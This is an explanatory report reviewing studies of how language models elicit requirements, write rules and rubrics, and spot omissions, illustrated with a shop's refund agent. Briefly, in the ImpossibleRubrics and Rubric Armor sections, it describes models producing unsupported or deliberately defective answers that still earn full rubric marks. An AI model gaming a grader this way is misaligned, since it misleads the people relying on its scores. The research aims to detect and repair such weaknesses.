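| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 31% | 23% | under 1% | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15% | 21% | 20% | 1% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 20% | 19% | under 1% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 12% | 16% | under 1% | 7.8 |
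| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 8% | 12% | under 1% | 6.4 |

The better models elicited a fair share of the interaction and content requirements, but none elicited more than 1% of the style requirements. Asking more questions didn't reliably help. GPT-5.2 nearly always used all 20 turns and elicited less than GLM-4.7 did in four. When the models reasoned before each question, they asked their useful questions earlier. But the elicitation rate rose for some models and fell for others, with DeepSeek's dropping from 32% to 19%. The rate also varied with the kind of site, from 27% for dashboards to 5% for online shops.

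All seven models have since been superseded. The low scores were also due in good part to the instructions the models received. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same group, ran GPT-5.1 through the same 101 interviews with several prompts. The model elicited 13% with a plain prompt, 39% with a three-sentence prompt telling it to "bombard" the stakeholder with questions, and 52% with a prompt built around common interviewer mistakes.

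The group's own interviewer, OntoAgent, reached 69%. It works from an ontology, here a tree of topics worth asking about, which Jin and colleagues call an "experience ontology". A model builds the tree from written requirements for other websites, not from past interviews, and sorts what it finds under three headings that experts fixed in advance. For example, it might put "search" under "interaction", and a detail such as sorting rules under "search", along with a question about it. Before the interview starts, OntoAgent ranks the branches by their relevance to the opening request. It ranks the remaining details again before each question and drops a branch once the stakeholder has rejected it. The language model then only has to word the next question.

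Jin and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The tree alone raised the elicitation rate from 13% to 41%. The first ranking raised it to 58%, repeating the ranking raised it to 64%, and dropping branches raised it to 69%. The method also worked with six other models, with rates between 55% and 68%. So a good list of topics helped more than any other part, and made the choice of model less important.

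Almost all of OntoAgent's advantage over the best prompt, the mistake-based one, came from style requirements, where it elicited 55% and the prompt 17%. It elicited 74% of interaction requirements, against 70% for the prompt, and 64% of content requirements, against 65%. The three headings of its tree are interaction, content and style, the same categories ReqElicitGym uses to sort the hidden requirements, and the written requirements behind the tree came from the training portion of the same website benchmark. The researchers kept the test scenarios out of the tree, so OntoAgent wasn't copying answers, but the tree still had a branch for every category of hidden requirement. A shop that wants a tree for refunds has to choose its own headings, and if nobody thinks of "whose card" as a topic, the interviewer will go through every branch without asking about it.

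### Interviews with people

The three-sentence prompt comes from an earlier experiment with human stakeholders. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which is now long out of date, conduct 33 interviews. Most of the interviewees were computer science students, who read a description of a hair salon or a ski resort and then played its owner or manager. The researchers had listed 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the resort. With the short prompt, the chatbot fully elicited 60.9% of the requirements and partly elicited another 12.8%. A much longer prompt full of interviewing advice did no better, and two of the salon's requirements never came out in any interview that used it.

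Participants also rated transcripts for common interviewer mistakes, such as asking overlong questions or taking topics in a confusing order. Korn and colleagues compared these ratings with those of 18 interviews that trained students had conducted in an earlier study, and found about the same level of mistakes. The chatbot was better than the students at asking which features mattered most and at summing up. The comparison covered only mistakes and included no professional analysts. Korn and colleagues give no elicitation rate for the students, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human interviewer would have elicited more than 61%.

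Two of the chatbot's behaviors matter for omissions. When an interviewee seemed short of time, it quickly ended the conversation and skipped its closing questions, including the one about who else it should talk to. For the shop, that question might have led to the cashier. With the short prompt, about 15% of its questions introduced ideas the interviewee had not raised, such as loyalty programs. Some interviewees welcomed these suggestions, but an invented requirement can easily enter the draft when someone politely answers "yes, why not".

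People can also do the interviewing and leave the analysis to a model. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, tried this with 12 interviews, each about an hour long, from the cybersecurity company eSentire. Their tool, LENS, uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 first to extract the requirements stated in the interview, and then to infer unstated ones from what people said about their work, with a description of the company's software tools as background.

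For stated requirements, LENS found everything on the researchers' reference list, a recall of 100%, but only 73% of what it reported was correct. The harmonic mean of these two figures, known as the F1 score, was 84.4%. This was the best of four runs at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The other three scored between 56.5% and 78.0%. Sivakumar and colleagues picked the best temperature using the same transcripts they report results on, so LENS would probably score lower on new interviews. Their figures imply a reference list of only about 16 requirements, so a single miss would have lowered recall by 6 points. In two thirds of the false alarms, somebody had only mentioned doing a task by hand, and LENS recorded a request to automate it.

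LENS also inferred 104 unstated requirements. Two experts from the company rated how much time each requirement would save, and on average they expected a moderate or large saving from 75% of them. The experts agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The 75% measures precision, so it shows that about 78 suggestions were useful but doesn't show how many useful ones LENS missed. Those 78 would be most of the company's unstated needs if it had 100 in total, but only 8% if it had 1,000.

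A suggestion can also save time without being a requirement. Sivakumar and colleagues define a latent requirement as a plausible opportunity to introduce software, so LENS looks for work to automate. It might well suggest that the shop automate account freezes, but it is less likely to suggest the kind of rule a behavioral specification needs, such as that the agent must never freeze an honest customer's account.

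### Newer models

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 tasks adapted from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork. The hidden requirements came from conversations between the actual clients and freelancers. The models could ask a simulated client as many questions as they liked. When they chose to stop, the client had fully disclosed between 33.6% and 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. These rates are higher than most of those in ReqElicitGym, even though *SWE-Clar* counted a requirement only if the client had disclosed every important part of it.

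Li and colleagues also measured how this affects the finished software. They had two of the smaller models build it without asking anything, after an interview, and with all the requirements provided. GPT-5.6 Luna passed every acceptance test on 6%, 49% and 75% of the tasks respectively, and GLM-5.3 Flash on 5%, 39% and 71%. The interviews helped a lot, but closed only about half to three fifths of the gap between asking nothing and having all the requirements. Some requirements were also lost after the client had disclosed them in full. When Li and colleagues later quizzed the nine models on the fully disclosed requirements, between 3% and 6% of the answers were wrong, and others were incomplete.

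Models that ask better questions don't always write better requirements documents. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had six models interview simulated users and then write a requirements document. Each document earned 1 for every true requirement it covered, 0 for every one it omitted and −1 for every one it contradicted, and its score was the average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest share of useful questions, 20%, but the best documents, with a score of 0.73. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest share, 33%, but scored only 0.36. GPT-5.6 Sol probably made good guesses about much of what it hadn't asked. The scoring favors guessing because it subtracts nothing for invented requirements. Interviews still helped all six models, raising the average score from 0.21 without questions to 0.49.

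Models often don't ask any questions at all. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports on agents that operate a computer for a simulated user who leaves some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions that agents asked across all models and tasks, only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% were about one the user had already stated.

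### Simulated and real stakeholders

Most of these results depend on a simulated stakeholder that can consult a complete list of its requirements at any time. People have no such list, and much of their knowledge is tacit, so the shop's manager may be unable to state a rule she follows every day. Real clients also give wrong answers, which usually nobody checks, whereas Li and colleagues had a third model check the simulated client's replies before the interviewer saw them. That model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and nearly half of those changed from wrong to right.

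Chen and colleagues measured how much elicitation depends on the way the stakeholder answers. They used real conversations between developers and coding agents to derive three kinds of user: experts who answer precisely, people who stay vague, and people who change their minds. Averaged over the six models, 45% of questions to the expert clarified at least one requirement, compared with 18% for the vague user and 21% for the one who changed their mind. A benchmark with only expert users would therefore make interviewers look more than twice as effective as they would be with vague ones. The models' ranking changed much less. The same two models asked the most productive questions with all three users, and GPT-5.6 Sol always came last. Comparisons between interviewers are therefore probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

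Jin and colleagues checked their simulated stakeholder against people. They replayed 33 interviews, containing 555 questions, and found that it disclosed requirements at much the same points as the human interviewees had, with a kappa of 0.73. But the simulated stakeholder's prompt included a note on whether each question was relevant, which largely determines whether it should disclose anything. The human data may also be weak. The 33 interviews, 15 about a hair salon and 18 about a ski resort, match those of Korn and colleagues in number and subject. If they are the same interviews, the "real users" were mostly students playing a role.

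Other comparisons of simulated and real users have mixed results. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators tried to identify the real user in pairs of coding sessions and chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that conversations with simulated and human users had similar lengths, but that simulated users asked questions and used polite phrases about twice as often. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated people were too cooperative or knew too much, so simulated users can be much more forthcoming than real ones even when they sound human.

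Using simulated users instead of people seems to matter less for training than for measurement. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that questioning strategies an assistant learned from simulated users also worked with people, although people answered fewer questions than the simulation had assumed. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task.

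The elicitation rate is the share of requirements uncovered from a list fixed in advance, so a more realistic stakeholder would not fix gaps in that list. In ReqElicitGym, the stakeholder answers questions about anything else by saying it doesn't care, even if a real owner would have cared a great deal. An interviewer that asked whose card may receive a refund would get no credit unless that rule was already on the list. Li and colleagues' list has a better basis because it comes from paying clients, but it also contains only what came up in conversation.

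Their records of the real conversations also suggest that any single interview may miss some requirements. On average, 69% of the requirements that clients added after the opening request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came later, and clients perhaps thought of some of them only once there was something to look at.

### Requirements that nobody states

A system may satisfy a requirement that no interview uncovered if its underlying model behaves that way by default. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often this happens. They collected 20 plausible requirements each for explaining code, advising travelers and describing products. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, in rotation, so that every requirement was included in some prompts and omitted from others. They counted an omitted requirement as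 guessed if at least 98% of the outputs still satisfied it.

The models guessed 41.1% of the missing requirements. They did best on format requirements, such as opening with a summary, guessing 70.7% of them. They guessed 22.9% of the requirements that apply only under some condition, such as warning a traveler about the weather. Many of the shop's missing rules are also conditional, since they matter only when a customer names another card or the database is down.

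The guesses were also unstable. A model's compliance with unstated requirements depended on what else was in the prompt, and varied more than twice as much as its compliance with stated ones. When Yang and colleagues replaced one version of a model with another, compliance also fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. GPT-4o became 48% less likely to make its output easy to skim between two versions released three months apart.

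These experiments used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3 models, all since superseded. The stronger models correctly guessed unstated requirements more often, and the documents that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote suggest that current models guess better still. Whether their guesses are steadier from one version to the next is less clear. Developers also couldn't solve the problem by stating every requirement, at least with the older models, whose performance fell by as much as 19% as prompts included more requirements.

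Many developers rely on reading outputs until something looks wrong. Yang and colleagues worked out how much reading this takes. Let *p* be the chance that a given output involves the requirement, violates it, and does so in a way that the reader notices. To have a 95% chance of noticing at least one violation, the developer has to read

*N* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*)

outputs. If a requirement applies to one output in five, the model violates it half the time and the reader never misses a violation, then *p* is 0.1 and *N* is about 29. Now suppose that one refund request in 200 names somebody else's card and the agent wrongly pays half of them. The manager would have to read about 1,200 conversations, and she would have to recognize the problem when she saw it.

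## What models leave out when they write rules and rubrics

Even if the manager has answered every question well, a model still has to turn her answers, and any information it has about refunds, into a list of rules. Judging whether a proposed rule belongs on the list is fairly easy, but writing the list is harder because it requires coming up with each rule and deciding when to stop.

### Listing and judging

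*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder listing is than judging for language models. Each of its 240 tasks used 15 English words and a simple condition, such as containing a double letter, so that nobody could dispute the complete answer. In one version, the model listed every word that met the condition, and in the other, it answered yes or no for one word at a time.

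The researchers scored the lists by set F1. If *S* is the correct set of words, *M* is the model's set, and the bars count the members of a set, then

F1 = 2|*M* ∩ *S*| / (|*M*| + |*S*|)

Suppose five of the words have a double letter, and the model lists four words, three of them correctly. Its score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.67. Omitting a word lowers the score, and so does adding a wrong one. The yes-or-no answers get an F1 score too, based on the words the model accepted. These are the results without step-by-step reasoning:

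| Model | Listing | Judging one word at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The gap was between 0.25 and 0.34 for the four Qwen models, and the largest model had about the same gap as one a fifth of its size. In a test with whole numbers and conditions such as "divisible by 3", the Qwen models judged almost perfectly, but their lists still scored only 0.66 to 0.79.

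Both versions of the task show the model every word, so the gap can't come from the model failing to think of a candidate. Part of the gap came from the format. When the models filled in a form with a checkbox for each word, they no longer had to copy words or decide when to stop, and the 14B model's listing score rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below its judging score of 0.76.

The models did much better when they could write a rule instead of a list. Chen and colleagues asked the three smaller Qwen models for a short program that tests whether a word meets the condition, then ran the programs on the same words. The resulting sets scored between 0.978 and 0.999. This was an easy request because the models only had to restate the prompt's condition as code.

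Most of these results come from older open models that had to answer without reasoning first. With a low level of reasoning, GPT-5.1's listing score rose to 0.98, equal to its judging score, and Opus 4.8's rose to 0.96, within 0.04 of its judging score. Reasoning probably helps because the model can check the words one by one before it writes the list.

A refund agent's requirements don't follow from any short rule, and the model has no set of candidates to check. In the experiment closest to this task, models had to list every word with a given meaning. The largest Qwen model found 58% of the synonyms in a standard lexical database, and the smallest found 23%. Chen and colleagues also pooled ten lists from the same model and had it check each entry. The pools contained at most 55% of the correct entries, and the checked lists were no better overall than a single attempt. They did not repeat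 either experiment with reasoning switched on, so current models may do better.

### Tests that are too strict or too lax

A missing entry makes a list of acceptable answers too strict, but it makes a list of requirements too lax. A response passes a list of acceptable answers if it matches *any* entry, so an omission causes some good responses to fail. A response passes a list of requirements only if it meets *every* entry, so an omission lets some bad responses pass. Surplus entries have the reverse effect, making a list of acceptable answers too lax and a list of requirements too strict.

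| | Entry missing | Surplus entry |
|---|---|---|
| List of acceptable answers | Too strict | Too lax |
| List of requirements | Too lax | Too strict |

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on day 45. If the rubric lists acceptable replies but omits "refuse, but offer store credit", an agent that politely offers credit fails, even if the shop would have been happy with that reply. A rubric that lists requirements can have the opposite problem, because an agent that refunds a stranger will pass if the rubric omits the requirement about whose card may receive the money.

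The word lists in these experiments contain acceptable answers, but nobody can list every correct program. For code, Chen and colleagues had the models write tests from descriptions of 164 programming problems, then ran the tests on 1,560 solutions known to be correct and 904 known to be wrong. The Qwen models' tests rejected at least 94% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. Tests by GPT-5.1 accepted 36% of the correct solutions, and tests by Opus 4.8 accepted 44%.

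These tests were too strict because they contained invented requirements and wrong expected results. In a closer study of one Qwen model, 70% of its test suites ran properly but rejected the benchmark's own reference solution. Some tests required the program to raise an error on inputs that were not in the description. Reasoning helped less reliably here than on the word lists. It raised the F1 score of Opus 4.8's suites from 0.65 to 0.86 but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

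The models were much better at choosing what to test than at working out the expected results. When the researchers replaced each wrong expected result with the output of a correct program, the share of one model's suites that accepted the reference solution rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still rejected about 95% of wrong solutions. This suggests that a model drafting a behavioral specification may be more useful for proposing situations than for deciding what the agent should do in them.

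The findings carry over only partly to lists of requirements. Listing is probably still difficult, since a writer of requirements also has to choose entries and decide when to stop, without a rule to restate. The direction of the error doesn't carry over, because omitting a requirement makes a test laxer. Judging entries may also be harder than in the experiments, where any reader could check a word for a double letter. Whether a rule belongs in the shop's specification depends on the shop. A single draft can also be too strict in one place and too lax in another, for example by demanding a photograph of every receipt while allowing refunds to a stranger's card.

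Chen and colleagues also describe errors in answer keys that models wrote for school exercises. An automated evaluator attributed 316 failures to missing answers and 33 to extra ones. But when it graded failed items of this type again, it reached the same verdict only 25% of the time, so the figures show at most which error was more common. They also concern acceptable answers rather than requirements, so they aren't evidence that models omit requirements ten times as often as they invent them.

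### Criteria that experts write and models omit

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly compare model-written rubrics with expert ones. Their benchmark has 1,147 instructions, each with two responses and a human verdict on which is better. They favored complex instructions and pairs in which the worse response looks attractive, perhaps because it is longer or better formatted. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The criteria include needs that the instruction implies but doesn't state, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

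Five methods of using models to generate rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria. The method with the highest recall starts from broad criteria that people chose. Of the criteria that the models wrote, 54% to 76% matched none of the experts'. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, but some may be reasonable, because the reviewer kept only the expert criteria that the annotators agreed were essential.

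The missing criteria made a large difference to the verdicts. GPT-5.1 picked the better response in 51.5% of pairs without a rubric, 54.6% with a rubric it had written itself, and 82.9% with the experts' rubric. Across seven judge models, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the experts' rubrics than with the models' own. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, since the researchers selected pairs that mislead a careless judge.

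Accuracy stayed roughly flat when models used more computing, whether to sample up to 32 rubrics per instruction or to run several rounds of refinement. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with just two of the experts' criteria, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric it wrote itself.

Zhang and colleagues give examples of what the models neglected. In one, a user asks for a program that converts database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which is unrealistic. The expert rubric requires the response to admit this and define which cases it supports. The model's rubric calls for particular software libraries that the user never mentioned, and it favors a response that falsely claims to handle everything. In another, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The experts want the response to ask for the rate, but the model's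 rubric checks the arithmetic of an answer that assumes 3%.

Safety criteria were missing too. On the safety instructions, judges using rubrics written by Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in fewer than 30% of pairs, compared with about 90% for judges using the experts' rubrics, which specify when to refuse.

In all these cases the right response is to do something other than what the user asked, such as refusing, asking a question or admitting a limit. The models wrote criteria for doing the task well but left out the conditions for not doing it as asked. A behavioral specification depends heavily on such conditions. The shop's draft also leaves them out. It covers how to handle a refund request but not when the agent should stop and ask who owns the card.

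Newer models still make this mistake. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a few documents and a question that the documents can't answer, and asked for a rubric. One question calls for a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection, so an honest answer has to explain that no probability can be derived. A rubric by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if the absence of trials showed that the drug never works. Another model, instructed to write whatever would score best, answered 0.0% and earned 100 out of 100 points, while the honest answer earned 36.

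Across 150 such tasks, an unsupported answer scored at least as well as the honest one in 8% of cases with rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, 10% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 26% with GPT-5.4 mini. These percentages are rough because another model judged which answers were unsupported. On a harder subset of 45 tasks, changing that model's configuration moved the rate for the same rubrics and answers from 33% to as high as 76%. With rubrics based on the researchers' own notes of what the documents permit, no unsupported answer scored as well as the honest one on those 45 tasks, so it was possible to write a rubric that worked.

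Giving a model examples from the same field seems to help. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared rubrics by Qwen3 14B, a small open model, with rubrics that physicians had written for medical conversations. The model's rubrics matched the physicians' poorly when it was given only the conversation, and more closely when it was also given physicians' rubrics for similar conversations. A shop could likewise give the model rules that another shop's staff had reviewed, though those rules would also contain the other shop's omissions.

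### Functional specifications at a consulting company

*Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (Pasquale, Piemontese et al., 2025) compared model-written requirements with those that analysts at Fincons, an IT consulting company, had written for a real product. The study covered one part of a system for managing digital rights, which shows where and when a customer may distribute a film. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B were given summaries of two presentations and the minutes of several meetings, and had to write user stories, which are short requirements of the form "As a sales manager, I want to search for available content so that I can sell it".

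The analysts had written 19 user stories. GPT-3.5 wrote 13, GPT-4o 20 and Llama 14, but these counts are a poor measure of coverage. GPT-4o, for example, split one of the analysts' stories about searching into six. When the researchers matched the stories by content, all three models had missed some of the same ones. They attribute this to the documents, which contained little or nothing on those points. The analysts knew about them from their work and had never written them down.

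Two steps in the procedure may also have lost requirements. The models worked from summaries, and Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that summarizing can drop critical information. The researchers also ran each model 30 times and kept the stories and wording that recurred most often. This removes odd results, but it could also remove a correct requirement that appeared in only one run.

An automatic check of the stories' form found defects in 37% of the analysts' stories, 10% of GPT-4o's and 7% of Llama's. The analyst who had written the original documents found the models' stories clear but incomplete, and the longer specifications too shallow to guide development. She estimated that starting from such drafts would save 10% to 15% of the time. This is one person's opinion, based on comparing the drafts with her own work, and the researchers used models available in mid-2024. Newer models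 could read the original documents, so no information would be lost in summarizing them.

Other comparisons are more favorable. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026) cites a study in which specifications by GPT-4 and CodeLlama were about as complete as those of entry-level engineers, and another in which model-written user stories covered about as much as human-written ones but were less diverse. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) gives most of the small open models it tested about 4 out of 5 for completeness, but only 2 or 3 for fidelity and conciseness. Specifications with these results could still have serious omissions, because entry-level engineers omit requirements too, and a rater without an independent list of what a document should contain may rate it as highly complete just because it covers the expected headings.

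### Candidates that are found and then dropped

The RubricBench results could mean that models never generate the missing criteria, or that they generate them but leave them out of the final list. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) separated these two explanations by having a model generate as many candidate criteria as possible, then choosing among them. Their tasks came from due diligence, the checking of a company or supplier before a deal, and each included business documents and a rubric by legal experts. They developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, which had 58 to 73 expert criteria each.

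They used GPT-5.6 Sol in five procedures:

- One proposes criteria freely from the task and documents, in four separate runs.
- One goes through the contracts provision by provision.
- One follows each person, company or other entity from document to document and checks for consistency.
- One starts from the stated facts and asks whether the finished work reflects them.
- One returns to existing candidates and restores details, such as amounts and dates, that the first wording left out.

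Together these produced between 336 and 478 candidates per task, which covered 87.6% of the expert criteria on average. That is too many for a usable rubric, so the researchers ranked the candidates without looking at the expert rubric. They scored each candidate by its average similarity in meaning to the five candidates most like it, assuming that recurring ideas were probably important. For comparison, they also made a ranking using the expert rubric, choosing at each step the candidate that covered the most remaining criteria.

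| Candidates kept | Expert criteria covered, ranked by similarity | Expert criteria covered, ordered with the expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

Ranking by similarity lost more than half of the expert criteria at 60 candidates, although the pool contained them. Suppose the pool for the shop includes six versions of "refuse requests after 30 days" and one "refund only to the original card". The six versions get high scores because they resemble one another, and the rule about cards ranks last because it resembles none of them, so a manager who keeps the top six gets the same rule six times. Any selection that rewards repetition has this weakness, and the study at Fincons may have had it too.

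Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that ranking, rather than generation, limits the rubrics. Their figures support this for their own ranking method, which is crude. The better ordering needs the expert rubric, so it shows what a perfect selector could achieve but not how to build one. Having a language model prune the pool lowered the F1 score by about 0.10, but the researchers tried only two ways of doing so. A single request to the same model, without any ranking, recovered 78% of the expert criteria on average. The researchers do not report how long those rubrics were, but a user who collected a large pool and kept the top 60 could easily end up with fewer of the expert criteria than a single request would have recovered.

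The experiments on generation are more encouraging. Adding a search through contract provisions raised recall by 10 points, adding one that follows entities across documents raised it by 9, and adding one that starts from stated facts raised it by 6. More output from the existing searches added at most 1.5 points. Similarly, RubricBench found that more samples didn't help, and in the interview experiments a tree of topics helped a model more than extra questions did. A manager who wants more candidate rules should therefore ask for them from different starting points, such as each tool the agent can use, each field in the customer database and each clause of the payment provider's contract. A field for the cardholder's name might well raise the question of whose card receives the money.

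The test used only four tasks, all from one kind of legal work. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the candidates to the expert criteria, and nobody checked the matches by hand, so the 87.6% could be too high. The researchers also helped the method by studying the expert rubrics for the 16 development tasks and building a library of 119 calculations from them. Above all, the documents contained much of what the experts wanted. For example, one expert criterion requires the summary to include the total contract value of $43.2 million, which a model can find by reading the contract, whereas no document explains the shop's unwritten rules.

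Models therefore fail in both ways, and the source material probably determines which failure matters more. When the documents contain the requirements, a current model finds most of them, but many can be lost when somebody shortens the list. When the model has only a short instruction, or documents that omit what the staff know, it never lists some of the requirements. RubricBench doesn't show which failure occurred, because Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of verdicts as they added samples, not how many expert criteria the samples contained. The extra samples may have included some of the missing criteria, but also so many poor ones that the verdicts didn't improve.

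An auditor can recover a candidate rule that somebody dropped much more easily than one that nobody thought of. The manager can keep the full pool of candidates and have someone review the rules that didn't make the final list, especially those unlike any other. Even on the due diligence tasks, however, some criteria could not be recovered. In one development task, 20% of the remaining misses required knowledge from outside the documents, and 15% concerned the finished work as a whole.

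### Testing a rubric with bad answers

A rubric that is too lax will give full marks to some bad answer, so one way to find its omissions is to look for such an answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this search. In one of their examples, a user asks about the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the response names Paris. A response that names Paris and places it in Asia gets full marks. Their system, RubricArmor, repairs such a rubric in rounds:

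1. An attacking model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect, and names the defect.
2. A grading model checks that the response really gets full marks.
3. A separate judge model checks that the defect is present and makes the response substantially worse.
4. A repair model revises the rubric so that it catches the defect.
5. The grading model confirms that the bad response now loses marks, and a reviewing model checks that the valid criteria have survived.

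The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs. On average, the original rubrics identified the better response in 70.1% of pairs and the repaired rubrics in 77.1%. The repaired rubrics scored 3.1 points higher than the best competing method.

The method worked well only when the attacking model wrote out the bad response. When it only described what might be wrong with the rubric, accuracy rose to just 71.7%. When it wrote responses without deliberate defects, accuracy reached 72.8%. The other models can check a complete bad response, but a description of a possible defect may be mistaken, and the repair can then add an invented requirement.

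The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66. So much of the improvement probably came from making vague criteria precise, and it is unclear how many missing requirements the method found. Yang and colleagues point out that the judge model's errors can also enter the rubric. The judge would probably flag an agent that refunds a stranger's card, but not one that breaks a shop-specific rule such as the 30-day window.

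The attacks also don't search for good responses that the rubric rejects, so they are poorly suited to finding invented requirements. Chen and colleagues used the opposite check for their code tests, discarding any suite that rejected a solution known to be correct. For most of the models, this reduced the share of correct solutions rejected from 58–92% to 5% or less, but it also discarded most of the suites. The shop could similarly test the rubric on a few conversations that an experienced employee handled well. If one fails because the employee never asked for a photograph of the receipt, the manager can ask whether the shop has ever needed one.

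## Reviewing a draft for what is absent

The manager can see the photograph rule in the rubric, ask who needs it, and delete it if nobody does. Nothing in the draft covers whose card receives a refund, so she has nothing to question there. An open-ended review, in which a colleague or a second model reads the draft and looks for problems, therefore tends to remove rules more reliably than it adds missing ones.

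Suppose a draft contains 15 of the 20 requirements that a system must satisfy, plus 5 invented ones. A reviewer deletes 4 of the invented requirements, which raises the share of correct entries from 75% to 94%. Recall, the share of the 20 requirements that the draft contains, is still 75%. If the reviewer also deletes one real requirement by mistake, 93% of the entries are still correct, but recall falls to 70%. The draft looks much better after these deletions, but deleting entries cannot add the missing requirements.

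*Judging Is Not Enumerating*, by Chen and colleagues, generalizes the argument by imagining a reviewer who can always tell whether a given rule belongs in a specification. This reviewer can test every invented rule because it appears in the draft. To test a missing rule, the reviewer must first think of it, which the drafting model has already failed to do. Suppose two shops have the same draft, but one allows refunds to any card and the other needs a rule forbidding them. A reviewer who tests only the rules in the draft gets the same answers at both shops. If the manager knew that her shop needed exactly 20 rules, she could tell that some were missing, but not which ones.

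The argument shows that such a review can't prove a draft complete, but reviewers can still notice omissions because they can propose rules of their own.

### Finding deleted lines

Finding omissions is easiest when the reviewer also has the complete text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed models a poem, a sequence of numbers, or a set of code changes, along with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. A simple program can solve this task perfectly by comparing the two versions.

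The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, reached an average F1 score of 71%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes. Three models also had to find lines that the researchers had inserted. They scored about 99% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. On deleted lines, they scored 30% to 74% on the poems and 29% to 36% on the code. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and probably stand out in a computer program, which may explain part of the difference.

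Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier parts of its input. The model computes a key for each position in the text and gives more weight to positions whose keys match the current query. A deleted line has no position in the shortened copy, so it has no key there. The original still contains the line, but the model has to establish that nothing in the copy matches it.

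To test this explanation, the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line. The average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 67% to 83%, and its score on code changes rose from 36% to 65%. A row of underscores worked nearly as well. These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because a marker also reveals where each gap is and how many there are. An auditor can't use these markers, because placing one requires knowing where the gap is.

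All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In the poems and number sequences, the models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may also struggle with a draft that lacks only a rule or two. When two versions of a draft exist, the manager can use a file-comparison program instead of a model to list every removed line, but usually no complete version exists.

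### Seeded errors in answer keys

Chen and colleagues tested reviewers that had to come up with the missing entries themselves. They gave a model an answer key listing the words with a given meaning, and asked it to remove wrong words and add missing ones. Some keys were correct, some contained two wrong words, and some had two seeded omissions, which are words the researchers had deliberately removed.

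| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words recovered | Unsupported words added to each correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models recovered only 10% to 15% of the missing words. They added about one word even to keys that needed none, but they seldom added the right ones. The largest model recovered more, but it also added five or six words to each correct key. Some of these may be real synonyms that the reference dictionary lacks. Still, a manager with a reviewer like this would get a few of her missing rules along with many invented ones.

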